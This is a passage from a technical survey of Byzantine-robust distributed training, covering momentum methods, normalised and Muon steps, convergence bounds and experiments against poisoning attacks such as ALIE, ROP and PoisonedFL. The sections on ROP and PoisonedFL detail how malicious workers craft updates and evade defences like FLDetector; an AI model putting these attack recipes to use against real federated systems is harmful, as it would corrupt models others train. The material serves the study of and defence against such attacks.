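| Byz-VR-DM21 | 59.4% | 61.4% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 79.0% |

On evenly split data, the second average did not help. Byz-DM21 was slightly behind Byz-EF21-SGDM in four columns and almost 7 points behind under label flipping. On unevenly split data, the second average helped greatly under ALIE and inner-product manipulation, where the accuracy of Byz-EF21-SGDM collapsed. Because $\beta$ was 0.9 throughout, double momentum also averaged over twice as many rounds. A run of Byz-EF21-SGDM at $\beta \approx 0.95$ would be needed to separate the effect of the second average from that of the longer averaging period.

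Byz-VR-DM21 had the highest accuracy in every test that used RFA on evenly split data, and in most of the other tests. It also computed two gradients per batch, twice as many as Byz-DM21 over the same number of rounds. On unevenly split data, however, BR-DIANA did best under ALIE with all three aggregation rules. With the trimmed mean, Byz-VR-DM21's lowest accuracy across the attacks was 54.3%, compared with 56.3% for Byz-DM21.

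The same comparison on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, produced smaller differences. With RFA, Byz-DM21 reached 79.0% to 81.5% under the four attacks, Byz-VR-DM21 reached 79.4% to 81.7%, and Byz-EF21-SGDM reached 72.9% to 80.2%. In a separate test on a9a with unequal data and no double-momentum baseline, Byz-VR-DM21 converged fastest under sign and label flipping, but Byz-VR-MARINA did better under inner-product manipulation, as did another variance-reduced method under ALIE.

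The ALIE attack in these experiments may be weaker than it could be. The attackers shifted the compressed changes, and under error feedback the server adds each change to its copy of the sender's vector. A shift in the same direction every round therefore accumulates and tends to move the attackers' copies away from the honest ones, where a robust rule can reject them. An attacker that kept its copy at a small, constant distance from the honest average would be harder to detect.

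## Normalised and orthogonalised momentum steps

In most of the methods described so far, the server moves the model by $\eta$ times the aggregate. A false vector that gets past the aggregation rule can therefore change both the direction and the length of the step. Normalised methods keep worker momentum and robust aggregation but fix the step length in advance.

### Normalised momentum

The server aggregates the workers' momenta into $R_t$ as before and then steps

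$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{R_t}{\|R_t\|}.$$

Dividing the aggregate by its norm makes the model move a distance of $\eta$ per round, whatever the attackers send. It also makes damped and undamped momentum equivalent under Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean, because multiplying every message by $1/(1-\beta)$ multiplies the aggregate by the same factor, which the normalisation cancels.

Let $e_t = R_t - \nabla F(x_t)$ be the total error of the aggregate. The inner product of the true gradient with the unit vector $R_t/\|R_t\|$ is at least $\|R_t\| - \|e_t\|$, and $\|R_t\|$ is at least $\|\nabla F(x_t)\| - \|e_t\|$. Smoothness then gives

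$$F(x_{t+1}) \le F(x_t) - \eta\,\|\nabla F(x_t)\| + 2\eta\,\|e_t\| + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}.$$

For small $\eta$, the inequality guarantees progress when the error is less than half as long as the gradient. The factor of 2 makes this condition conservative. If the gradient has length 2 and the error length 1, the inequality does not guarantee progress, but the step is at most 30 degrees from the direction of steepest descent and, for small $\eta$, gives at least 87% of the decrease in loss that an error-free step would. Only an error longer than the gradient can turn the step uphill, and even then the loss rises by at most $\eta\|\nabla F(x_t)\| + L\eta^2/2$.

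Normalisation does not change where a persistent attack leads. On a quadratic loss, a constant shift in the aggregate makes the model settle around the same wrong point as with ordinary steps. Near a stationary point, normalisation can help the attacker, because it scales up a short aggregate that is mostly error to full length. The step size therefore has to be small, and worker momentum is still needed to reduce the error.

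### Equal data and the choice of batch size

Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed this method for workers with identically distributed data. For a $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust rule and batches of $b$ examples, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise of a single example, they prove

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_t)\| \le \frac{2(F(x_0)-F^*)}{\eta T}+\frac{10\,\eta L}{1-\beta}+9\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-f}}+\sqrt{2c\,\delta}\right)\left(\frac{1}{(1-\beta)T}+\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt b}.$$

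With $1-\beta$ of order $T^{-1/2}$ and $\eta$ of order $T^{-3/4}$, the bound on the gradient norm falls as $T^{-1/4}$. This is the same rate as for ordinary worker momentum, whose bound on the *squared* gradient norm falls as $T^{-1/2}$.

The bound also suggests a batch size for a fixed total number of gradients, where larger batches mean fewer rounds. With the trimmed mean and 5 attackers among 25 workers, the best batch is about 30 times as large as without attackers. Larger batches reduce the noise that attackers can hide in, which matters more than the lost rounds.

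Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 and eight workers, using $\beta = 0.9$ and the same number of passes through the data in every run. With the geometric median, the best batch size per worker was 32 without attackers, 128 with one ALIE attacker and 256 with three. The table shows final accuracies with three attackers.

| Attack and method | Krum | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Centered clipping |
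|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALIE** | | | | |
| Ordinary step, batch 32 | 38.6% | 63.1% | 33.1% | 72.8% |
| Normalised step, batch 32 | 43.5% | 69.5% | 61.3% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary step, batch 512 | 83.4% | 87.0% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Normalised step, batch 512 | 85.1% | 89.1% | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| **Inner-product manipulation** | | | | |
| Ordinary step, batch 32 | 10.0% | 78.4% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| Normalised step, batch 32 | 10.0% | 88.6% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
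| Ordinary step, batch 512 | 10.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| Normalised step, batch 512 | 10.0% | 89.1% | 84.7% | 89.3% |

Larger batches accounted for most of the improvement under ALIE, while normalisation helped more under inner-product manipulation. Krum stayed at chance level throughout, but its guarantee requires at least nine workers when three are Byzantine, and there were only eight. Normalisation cannot correct a bad selection by Krum. If Krum selects a forged vector $-0.1\,\bar m_t$, an ordinary step moves uphill by a tenth of the honest step length, and a normalised step by the full length.

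### Losses whose curvature grows

Fixed-length steps have a clearer advantage on losses that are not $L$-smooth for any $L$. For example, the curvature of $x^4$ is $12x^2$, which has no upper limit. Gradient descent from $x=10$ with a step size of 0.01 jumps to −30 and then to 1,050. A normalised step with the same step size moves $x$ from 10 to 9.99.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* covers such losses, under the name Byz-NSGDM for the method, and allows workers to hold different data. For twice-differentiable losses, $(L_0,L_1)$-smoothness means that the curvature at $x$ is at most $L_0 + L_1\|\nabla F_i(x)\|$. The loss $x^4$ qualifies with $L_0 = 16$ and $L_1 = 1$. The theorem uses the same orders of $\eta$ and $1-\beta$ as for equal data and gives

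$$\min_{t\le T}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_t)\| \le O(T^{-1/4}) + 4\kappa_1\zeta,$$

where $\kappa_1$ bounds the aggregation error by the *average distance* of the honest vectors from their mean, instead of their variance. The bound concerns the best round, which the server cannot identify.

For the geometric median with 5 attackers among 25 workers, $\kappa_1$ is 8/3 and the floor is $10.7\,\zeta$. As attackers become rare, the floor falls only to $8\zeta$, whereas the best floors based on variance shrink in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$. Malinovsky and colleagues show that when spread is measured by average distance, no rule can avoid a floor that stays above zero as attackers become rare. In the earlier example, 20 workers send 0 and five send 1. A rule with a finite $\kappa_1$ must output 0, which is wrong by 0.25 if the five are honest. The average distance from the honest average is then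 0.375, so $\kappa_1$ is at least 2/3. With one attacker among 100 workers, the lower bound is still about 1/2.

The experiments used 20 workers, three of them Byzantine, and applied nearest-neighbour mixing before the aggregation rule. On MNIST sorted by digit, Byz-NSGDM reached 86% accuracy under sign flipping, compared with 82% for ordinary momentum with decaying steps and 77% to 79% with constant steps. The methods were about equal under label flipping and under an attack labelled "mimic". After 50 honest rounds, that attack sends minus twice the honest average, which is inner-product manipulation at a scale of 2, rather than copying a worker.

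On the loss $\|x\|^4$ with ten parameters, Byz-NSGDM ended with a gradient norm about half that of ordinary momentum with constant steps. Because the gradient grows with the cube of the distance to the optimum, the model was only about 20% closer. Both methods had tuned step sizes and converged, so the test does not show the divergence that motivates the theory. The experiments also kept $\beta$ at 0.9, whereas the theorem lets it approach 1.

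### Heavy-tailed noise

The usual proofs assume that gradient noise has finite variance, which rare extreme values can make infinite. For example, the density $1.5\,x^{-2.5}$ for $x\ge1$ has mean 3 but infinite variance. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues assume only that $\mathbb{E}\|g_{i,t}\|^h \le G^h$ for some $h$ between 1 and 2. This also bounds the norm of the true gradient by $G$ everywhere, which excludes a quadratic loss on an unbounded domain.

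In their algorithm, each honest worker shortens any gradient longer than a threshold before adding it to its momentum. The server then aggregates the momenta and takes a normalised step. Because the length of the step is certain, the descent inequality holds in every round of every run, and not just on average. Tao and colleagues use this to prove a bound that holds with high probability for a single run. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls as

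$$T^{-\frac{h-1}{3h-2}}$$

down to a floor of order $\sqrt\kappa\,\zeta$. The exponent is 1/4 at $h=2$, 1/5 at $h=1.5$ and 1/8 at $h=1.2$, so halving the vanishing part takes 16, 32 and 256 times as many rounds, respectively. With mixing, $\kappa$ is proportional to $\delta$, and the floor matches the lower bound of order $\sqrt\delta\,\zeta$.

Tao and colleagues state the same guarantee for workers that clip the momentum instead of the gradients, but the theorem is false as stated. It relies on a lemma that the length of the momentum shrinks to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1, which is false whenever the gradients keep pointing the same way. The prescribed threshold does shrink, and eventually clips nearly every honest message to the same length. Suppose three honest workers have losses with minima at 0, 0 and 3, quadratic nearby and linear far away. The average loss is lowest at 1. With a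 tiny threshold, the two workers with minima at 0 outweigh the third, and the model settles near 0. The average gradient there has length 1, even though the theorem's bound goes to zero with no attackers and plain averaging.

In practice, the two forms of clipping performed almost identically. With 2 attackers among 10 workers, very unequal CIFAR-10 data and mixing, clipping gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points across five attacks and three aggregation rules. For instance, accuracy with Krum under ALIE rose from 43.9% to 47.9%. The largest gains were on MNIST under sign flipping, where accuracy with the geometric median rose from 72.5% to 87.5%. The baseline was the method of Allouah and colleagues, which neither clips nor normalises, so the gains may come from clipping or normalisation.

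### Orthogonalising a matrix

The weights of a neural network layer form a matrix, and a step can have a fixed shape as well as a fixed length. Suppose the aggregated momentum for one small layer is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. These factors are its singular values. The server can turn $M$ into a step in three ways:

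$$\text{normalised: } \begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.22\\0.22&0.67\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{signs: } \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{orthogonalised: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The momentum matrix $M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$ has singular values 4 and 2, with singular vectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Normalisation divides $M$ by its norm, which keeps the ratio of 4 to 2. Taking the sign of each entry gives a matrix of ones, which loses the direction (1, −1). Orthogonalisation keeps both directions and sets both singular values to 1. In general, it replaces a matrix with singular value decomposition $USV^\top$ by $UV^\top$.

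Muon, which Jordan and co-workers introduced in 2024, orthogonalises the momentum of each weight matrix before every step. It does this approximately, with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, one iteration replaces each singular value $s$ with $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. After $M$ is scaled to length 1, five iterations raise its smaller singular value from 0.447 through 0.626, 0.816, 0.953 and 0.997 to 1.000.

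Orthogonalisation can magnify small errors. Suppose the honest average has singular values 3 and 0, and the attackers add a component of size 0.1 in the direction whose singular value is 0. The orthogonalised step gives this false component the same weight as the true one, while a normalised step would give it only about 3% of the true component's weight. The immediate harm is small because the true gradient in that direction is zero, but a persistent error could move the model far in that direction.

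### The theorem for robust Muon

Malinovsky and colleagues combine worker momentum, robust aggregation and this step, and analyse all three shapes together. The server chooses

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_x \;\langle R_t, x\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_t\|_\circ \le \eta .$$

The step is normalised momentum if $\|\cdot\|_\circ$ is Euclidean length, a sign step if it is the largest absolute entry, and Muon if it is the largest singular value. The theorem uses the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ for gradients, which for Muon is the sum of the singular values, or 6 for $M$. The descent inequality has the same form as before, with $\|\cdot\|_*$ in place of Euclidean length.

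The proof makes two assumptions in this norm. The expected aggregation error is at most $c\delta$ times the average distance between two honest vectors, and the average distance of the honest workers' true gradients from $\nabla F$ is at most $B\|\nabla F(x)\|_* + \zeta$. If $4c\delta B < 1$, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|_* \le \frac{1}{1-4c\delta B}\left[\frac{F(x_0)-F^*}{\eta T}+\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big(1+\frac{4\beta}{1-\beta}\Big)+2V_1+2c\delta V_2+4c\delta\zeta+\frac{C_0}{(1-\beta)T}\right],$$

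with

$$V_1=\omega\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{(1+\beta)(n-f)}},\qquad V_2=\omega\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\beta)}{1+\beta}}.$$

Here $\omega$ converts Euclidean length into the dual norm. For Muon on a 512 × 512 matrix it is $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$. The last two columns of the table give the size of each term relative to its size at $\beta=0$.

| Term | What it measures | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=0.99$ |
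|---|---|---|---|
| $(F(x_0)-F^*)/(\eta T)$ | the loss still to be removed | 1 | 1 |
| $\frac{L\eta}{2}\big(1+\frac{4\beta}{1-\beta}\big)$ | curvature and old gradients | 37 | 397 |
| $2V_1$ | noise in the honest average | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| $2c\delta V_2$ | noise in which attackers can hide | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| $4c\delta\zeta$ | differences between workers' data | 1 | 1 |
| $C_0/((1-\beta)T)$ | the noisy first messages | 10 | 100 |

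Momentum reduces only the two noise terms. It increases the term for old gradients, which smaller steps can offset, and the term for the first messages, which shrinks with more rounds. The heterogeneity term remains for any step size and any $\beta$.

The condition $4c\delta B<1$ ensures that the aggregation error grows more slowly than the gradient. Honest vectors may differ by up to $2B\|\nabla F\|_*$ on average. The aggregation rule multiplies this by $c\delta$, and the descent inequality doubles it, which gives $4c\delta B\|\nabla F\|_*$. If this term reaches $\|\nabla F\|_*$, it cancels the guaranteed progress.

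Despite the notation, $c\delta$ does not approach zero as attackers become rare, because this definition also measures spread by average distance. An exact geometric median in the dual norm has $c\delta = 2(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)$. With 20% attackers this equals 8/3, so $B$ must be below 0.094. With many workers, no rule can have $c\delta$ below 2/3, so the theorem never covers a $B$ above 0.375. The breakdown limit $\delta < 1/(2+B^2)$, which uses variances and Euclidean length, would allow $B$ up to 1.73. Part of the restriction therefore seems to come from the proof method.

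If orthogonalisation is approximate, with an error of at most $\tau$ in each direction, the theorem's condition tightens further to $4c\delta B < 1-\tau$. Malinovsky and colleagues use five Newton–Schulz iterations in their experiments but do not verify a bound on $\tau$ for them.

### Extrapolated gradients

Workers can reduce the lag in their momentum by computing gradients ahead of the current model, at

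$$\bar x_t = x_{t-1} + \frac{x_t-x_{t-1}}{1-\beta}.$$

Suppose the loss is $x^2/2$, $\beta$ is 0.9 and the model moves from 10 to 9.9. The extrapolated point is 9. If the old momentum was the correct gradient, 10, the new momentum is $0.9\cdot10+0.1\cdot9 = 9.9$, which equals the gradient at the new model. Ordinary momentum would give 9.99.

The cancellation is exact only when the curvature is constant. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most $H$, the lag term $2\beta L\eta/(1-\beta)$ becomes $\beta H\eta^2/(1-\beta)^2$. To reach a gradient norm of $\varepsilon$, the noise term requires $1-\beta$ of order $\varepsilon^2$. The step size $\eta$ can then be of order $\varepsilon^{2.5}$, compared with $\varepsilon^3$ under the old lag term. The number of rounds is of order $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$, so it falls from $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$. Variance-reduced momentum reaches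 $\varepsilon^{-3}$, but each worker must compute two gradients per round.

Malinovsky and colleagues state the faster rate only for $\delta=0$. With attackers, disagreement among the honest gradients at the extrapolated point, where the average gradient may have a larger norm than at the current model, adds a term of $4c\delta B\,\beta L\eta/(1-\beta)$. This term is of the same order as the lag that extrapolation removed. It vanishes when $B=0$, so the faster approach to the heterogeneity floor may still hold with attackers if the honest workers' disagreement does not grow with the gradient.

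In a test on a quadratic loss with a 512 × 512 matrix, extrapolation reduced the final gradient by 50% without attackers and by 28% with 5 attackers among 25 workers.

### Better training or better resistance

The earlier CIFAR-10 comparison by Malinovsky and colleagues, with 5 attackers among 25 workers, very unequal data and bucketed RFA, also included ordinary steps and Muon. In their adaptive directional attack, each Byzantine worker sends

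$$\bar m_k - 0.1\sqrt{n-f}\;\mathrm{sign}(\bar m_k)\,\sigma_k$$

in coordinate $k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the honest momenta. This is a shift of $0.45\,\sigma_k$ against the current honest direction. Their version of ALIE shifts by only $0.1\,\sigma_k$. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 after training for 500 rounds.

| Step | No attack | Sign flipping | IPM | Mimic | Adaptive | Points lost to adaptive attack |
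|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.8% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.7% | 25.1% | 14.7 |
| Normalised | 49.0% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 30.4% | 18.6 |
| Signs | 54.3% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 41.3% | 13.0 |
| Muon | 88.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 74.0% | 14.0 |

Muon's accuracy is 32.7 points higher than that of sign steps under the adaptive attack, but it is already 33.7 points higher without an attack. The attack lowers Muon's accuracy by about as many points as it does for the other methods. Muon's average accuracy also doesn't show how poorly it does on its worst class, where accuracy falls from 72% without an attack to 25% under the adaptive attack.

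A further experiment tested resistance to attack separately from training speed. Ten ResNet-18 models first trained for 500 rounds with Muon and no attack. From each checkpoint, training continued for 200 rounds with either Muon or a step that normalises each weight matrix separately. Without an attack, Muon reached 91.4% accuracy and the normalised step 90.8%. The attacks were much stronger than before, with a directional shift 30 times as large and sign flipping at five times the honest length.

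| Step from the shared checkpoint | No attack | Directional | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 91.4% | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Normalised by matrix | 90.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

Muon lost 0.8 points less under the directional attack (95% interval −0.4 to 1.9) and 1.9 points less under sign flipping (0.6 to 3.3). Most of its lead in the main comparison therefore comes from faster training. The control does not cover attacks at the start of training, when a slow method may be more vulnerable.

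On ViT-Tiny without an attack, Muon reached 66.5% accuracy and the widely used optimiser AdamW reached 64.7%. Under the stronger directional attack, Muon fell to 25.3% and AdamW to 18.0%. Under the stronger sign-flipping attack, they fell to 31.7% and 21.5%. Muon lost less accuracy in both cases, but only its runs used worker momentum, so its orthogonalised step may not be the cause.

Muon does not make up for a weak aggregation rule. Under sign flipping, with malicious vectors the same length as honest ones, its accuracy was 25.8% with Krum, 28.0% with the coordinate-wise median and 88.3% with plain averaging, which did best. This attack only shortens the plain average, and Muon's step ignores length, so the shortening has no effect. Averaging lost this advantage once the attacker could query the aggregation rule.

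More momentum did not always help either. The table shows Muon's accuracy on ResNet-18 for different values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | No attack | Adaptive attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.5% | 73.4% | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 88.0% | 74.0% | 14.0 |
| 0.97 | 78.3% | 51.0% | 27.3 |

The best value was 0.7, and the damage from the attack grew steadily with $\beta$, possibly because this attack always pushes against the sign of the honest momentum. Without momentum, noise flips many of those signs from round to round, so the pushes partly cancel. At high $\beta$ the signs change slowly, so the attack becomes time-coupled. With such unequal data, momentum also leaves much of the spread between workers, so the attacker's shift shrinks less than it would if the spread were only noise.

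## Attacks on the history, changing attackers and absent workers

Worker momentum stores past gradients at the workers, and centered clipping clips new messages around the server's previous aggregate $R_{t-1}$. Attackers can usually compute $R_{t-1}$ exactly, because under the ordinary update it equals $(x_{t-1}-x_t)/\eta$ and the server sends both models to every worker.

### Aiming at the clipping centre

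Özfatura et al. (2022) point out in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* that ALIE and inner-product manipulation build their forged vectors around the current honest average $\bar m_t$, while the server clips around $R_{t-1}$. Suppose $\bar m_t$ is 3 units from $R_{t-1}$, the attackers add 1 unit of distortion at a right angle to that offset, and the clipping radius is 1. The forged vector is then 3.16 units from $R_{t-1}$, so clipping divides its offset by 3.16. This leaves 0.32 units of distortion and 0.95 units of movement towards the honest average, so the clipped attack mostly helps training.

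Their own attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), starts from the centre instead:

$$b_t = R_{t-1} + z\,p_t.$$

The attackers find the unit vector $p_t$ by taking a vector of ones and removing its component along a target that is mostly $R_{t-1}$. In a large model that component is usually small, so $p_t$ points in nearly the same direction every round. Clipping depends only on distance, so scales $z$ of 1, 10 and 100 worked equally well against clipping. Using $R_{t-1}$ alone as the target was also quite effective, and it doesn't require the attackers to see any honest messages. Checking angles would not expose the forged vectors either, because at $\beta = 0.9$ and a radius of 0.1 they had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the centre, compared with 0.2 for the honest average.

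A simple calculation shows how far this attack can move the aggregate. Suppose the honest average stays at $\bar m$, and the radius $\tau$ is so small that the server clips every message. Clipping multiplies the pull of an honest message at distance $D$ from the centre by $\tau/D$, while each attacker pulls with the full length $\tau$. The aggregate $R$ stops moving when

$$(1-\delta)\,\frac{\tau}{D}\,\|R-\bar m\| = \delta\,\tau, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \|R-\bar m\| = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,D.$$

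With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the error is a quarter of $D$ for any small clipping radius $\tau$, and worker momentum lowers the error by reducing $D$. If $\tau$ is larger than the spread of the honest messages, the server does not clip them, and the error becomes $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\tau$, which more momentum does not reduce.

Özfatura and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on evenly split CIFAR-10 data with 5 attackers among 25 workers. The table shows test accuracy at three values of $\beta$.

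| Rule | ROP, $\beta=0$ | ROP, 0.9 | ROP, 0.99 | ALIE, $\beta=0$ | ALIE, 0.9 | ALIE, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, radius 0.1 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 64.8% | 40.7% | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Centered clipping, radius 1 | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| RFA | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |

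At $\beta = 0.99$, the attack lowered the accuracy of centered clipping by up to 35 percentage points compared with training without attackers. Raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 recovered 25 points at a radius of 0.1 but only 3 points at a radius of 1. The calculation suggests this is because the larger radius may exceed the honest spread at $\beta = 0.99$. The attack also hurt RFA and the trimmed mean, which do not use $R_{t-1}$.

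Momentum still gave useful protection when there were few attackers. Without momentum, one ROP attacker among 25 workers reduced the accuracy of centered clipping to 57% or 60%, depending on the radius, while one ALIE attacker left it at 87%. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a radius of 1, accuracy under the single ROP attacker was 85.4%. These results do not contradict the 2021 convergence theorem, which assumes that the radius is matched to the spread among honest workers and that $\beta$ approaches 1 in longer runs.

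### Sequential clipping

Özfatura and colleagues propose a fix that makes the clipping centre harder to predict. The server sorts the workers by the cosine similarity between their messages and $R_{t-1}$, splits them in that order into three groups, and forms buckets by drawing one random worker from each group. It averages the first bucket, clips that average around $R_{t-1}$, and uses the result as the centre for the next bucket. With 25 workers there are nine buckets, and the attackers know the centre only for the first bucket.

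On CIFAR-10, sequential clipping with $\beta = 0.9$ was nearly as accurate as training without attackers. Özfatura and colleagues recommend using it with momentum because attackers whose messages fall into different groups, as they can under ALIE, may end up in the same bucket and reinforce each other.

The sorting may create a larger problem. Five attackers that send the same vector are next to each other in the sorted list, so they usually fall into one group. They are then placed in five different buckets, a majority of the nine. If their vector is long enough to dominate each bucket's average, clipping moves the centre by a full radius in their direction five times per round, and the four honest buckets cannot fully reverse this. The aggregate could then drift further away every round. The perturbations in the experiments had length 1, which was probably too short to cause this.

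### Testing the rule before attacking

Attackers who know the aggregation rule and have the honest messages, or good estimates of them, can run the rule themselves before choosing what to send. When Malinovsky and colleagues let attackers query RFA in this way, RFA still did substantially better than plain averaging. Their attack was bounded, so the result does not establish a limit on the damage a more thorough search could do.

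A search of this kind picks the message that does the most harm in the current round, and that message may push the model in a different direction from the previous one. To test how much consistency matters, Özfatura and colleagues reversed the sign of the ALIE shift every other round, and training with the trimmed mean converged normally. They also found that worker momentum makes ALIE more consistent, because the standard deviations across honest workers, which determine its direction, change more slowly. The cosine similarity between successive shifts rose from 0.94 without momentum to 0.999 at $\beta = 0.99$.

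### PoisonedFL

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, designed the PoisonedFL attack to keep the same direction throughout training. The attacker adds fake workers, for example by running phone emulators on a laptop. The attacker needs no data or messages from honest workers and does not have to know the server's aggregation rule.

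Before training, the attacker draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every parameter. In every round the fake workers push each parameter in the direction of its sign. The attacker sets the sizes of the pushes in three steps:

1. It subtracts a rescaled copy of its own last message from the last change in the global model. The result is a rough estimate of how much honest workers are changing each parameter, and it sets the relative sizes of the pushes.
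2. It makes the whole message $c$ times as long as the last change in the global model, starting with $c = 8$.
3. It checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If not, the server has probably been rejecting the messages, so the attacker lowers $c$ by 30%, though never below 0.5.

The check counts the parameters that moved in the direction of their assigned sign. If the attack had no effect, each parameter would match its sign with probability one half. In a model with a million parameters, a match rate of 50.12% passes the test at the 1% level, so the attacker can detect a faint influence.

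The experiments had 1,200 honest and 240 fake workers, and the server sampled 10% of them each round. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. FLDetector is a defence that looks for workers whose updates are inconsistent from round to round.

| Defence | No attack | ALIE | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 65.3% | 65.4% | 55.2% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5% | 65.7% | 45.5% | 10.0% |
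| Trimmed mean | 65.3% | 64.8% | 51.0% | 10.0% |
| FLDetector | 65.5% | 62.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A sample of 144 workers contained 24 fake ones on average, so rounds with an attacker majority cannot explain the collapse. On the Purchase data with the median, the model ended 709 units from its starting point under PoisonedFL and 25 units under ALIE. FLDetector classified all the fake workers as honest because they were highly consistent.

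Xie, Fang and Gong tested a defense in which the server looks for workers whose updates hardly ever change sign. It detected the original attack accurately. The attacker then reversed a random share of the signs in each round and made the values with reversed signs very small. Once that share exceeded about 8%, the detector found none of the fake workers, and the attack still ruined the model.

None of the eight defences tested against PoisonedFL uses momentum. The convergence theorems for worker momentum allow any false messages, including PoisonedFL's, but they assume that every worker takes part in every round. Momentum would make honest messages more alike, so a false message could differ less from them without being rejected, and PoisonedFL would respond by lowering its scale. The net effect is unknown. ROP, which also keeps a nearly constant direction, succeeded against worker momentum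 in tests.

### Attackers that change from round to round

A worker's history is useful evidence only if the worker stays honest or stays Byzantine. When the set of attackers can change freely each round, the 2021 lower bound for permutation-invariant methods extends to every method.

A server with memory can normally tell that bound's two problems apart, because the unusual values come from the same workers every time only when attackers send them. If attackers can take over a new random group in every round, the values come from randomly changing workers in both problems. A worker under attack can also add the false gradient to its stored average, as an honest worker would add a real one. The server's complete records, including who sent what, then look the same in both problems, so no algorithm can be close to both minima. As before, the number of attackers must grow with the logarithm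 of the number of rounds.

Worker momentum can fail after attackers switch workers only a few times. Suppose attackers control 5 of 25 workers, corrupt their stored averages, and then move to five new workers. After two moves, a majority of 15 workers hold corrupted averages. Ten of them are following the protocol again, but at $\beta = 0.99$ the corrupted part of an average takes 69 rounds to shrink by half and 458 rounds to fall to 1% of its original size. At $\beta = 0.9$, these times are 7 and 44 rounds.

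Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, describe an attack tailored to worker momentum that needs only about $\sqrt T$ changes in $T$ rounds. Their own method, DynaBRO, avoids carrying history from one round to the next. Let $A_N$ be the output of the aggregation rule when each worker averages $N$ gradients at the current model. In each round, the server draws a random number $J$, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. It then steps along

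$$A_1 + 2^J\big(A_{2^J} - A_{2^{J-1}}\big),$$

or along $A_1$ alone if $2^J$ exceeds $T$. The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing $J$, so the expected step is

$$A_1 + (A_2 - A_1) + (A_4 - A_2) + \cdots,$$

which adds up to the aggregate for the largest batch. For $T = 1{,}000$, the server gets the small bias of a 512-gradient batch while each worker computes only about nine gradients per round on average. In return the steps are noisier, with a variance that grows with $\log T$.

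In DynaBRO, changes in the set of attackers between rounds do no harm, because each step uses only gradients from the current round. This is compatible with the lower bound, in which the attackers change after every gradient. A DynaBRO worker may compute hundreds of gradients in one round, and their average serves as a short history.

If the attackers change during a round, a false difference multiplied by $2^J$ could do great damage. The server therefore drops the correction when $A_{2^J}$ and $A_{2^{J-1}}$ are further apart than honest noise would explain. For workers with identically distributed data and gradient noise of at most $\mathcal V$, Dorfman and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared gradient of order

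$$\mathcal V\sqrt{\frac{L\,(F(x_0)-F^*)\,(\kappa+1/n)}{T}} + \mathcal V^2\,(\kappa+1/n)\,\frac{T_d}{T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $T_d$ is the number of rounds during which the set changes. The method keeps its usual rate as long as $T_d$ is at most of order $\sqrt T$, or roughly 100 rounds in 10,000.

In a test on MNIST, 8 of 17 workers flipped the signs of their gradients, and a new random group took over every $K$ rounds. The server used the trimmed mean. Worker momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ failed at $K = 100$. With $\beta = 0.9$, it still did well at $K = 20$ but got worse when the attackers changed more often. These limits are close to $1/(1-\beta)$, roughly the number of rounds over which momentum averages. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable for every $K$ from 5 upwards.

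In experiments on CIFAR-10, 25 workers each turned Byzantine at random for a fixed number of rounds, during which they used inner-product manipulation against the coordinate-wise median. When about 9% of the workers were Byzantine at a time, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ was slightly better than DynaBRO. When about a third were, attackers had a majority in roughly 4% of rounds, and DynaBRO was much better. All methods computed the same total number of gradients. The experiments ran DynaBRO without its check for false differences.

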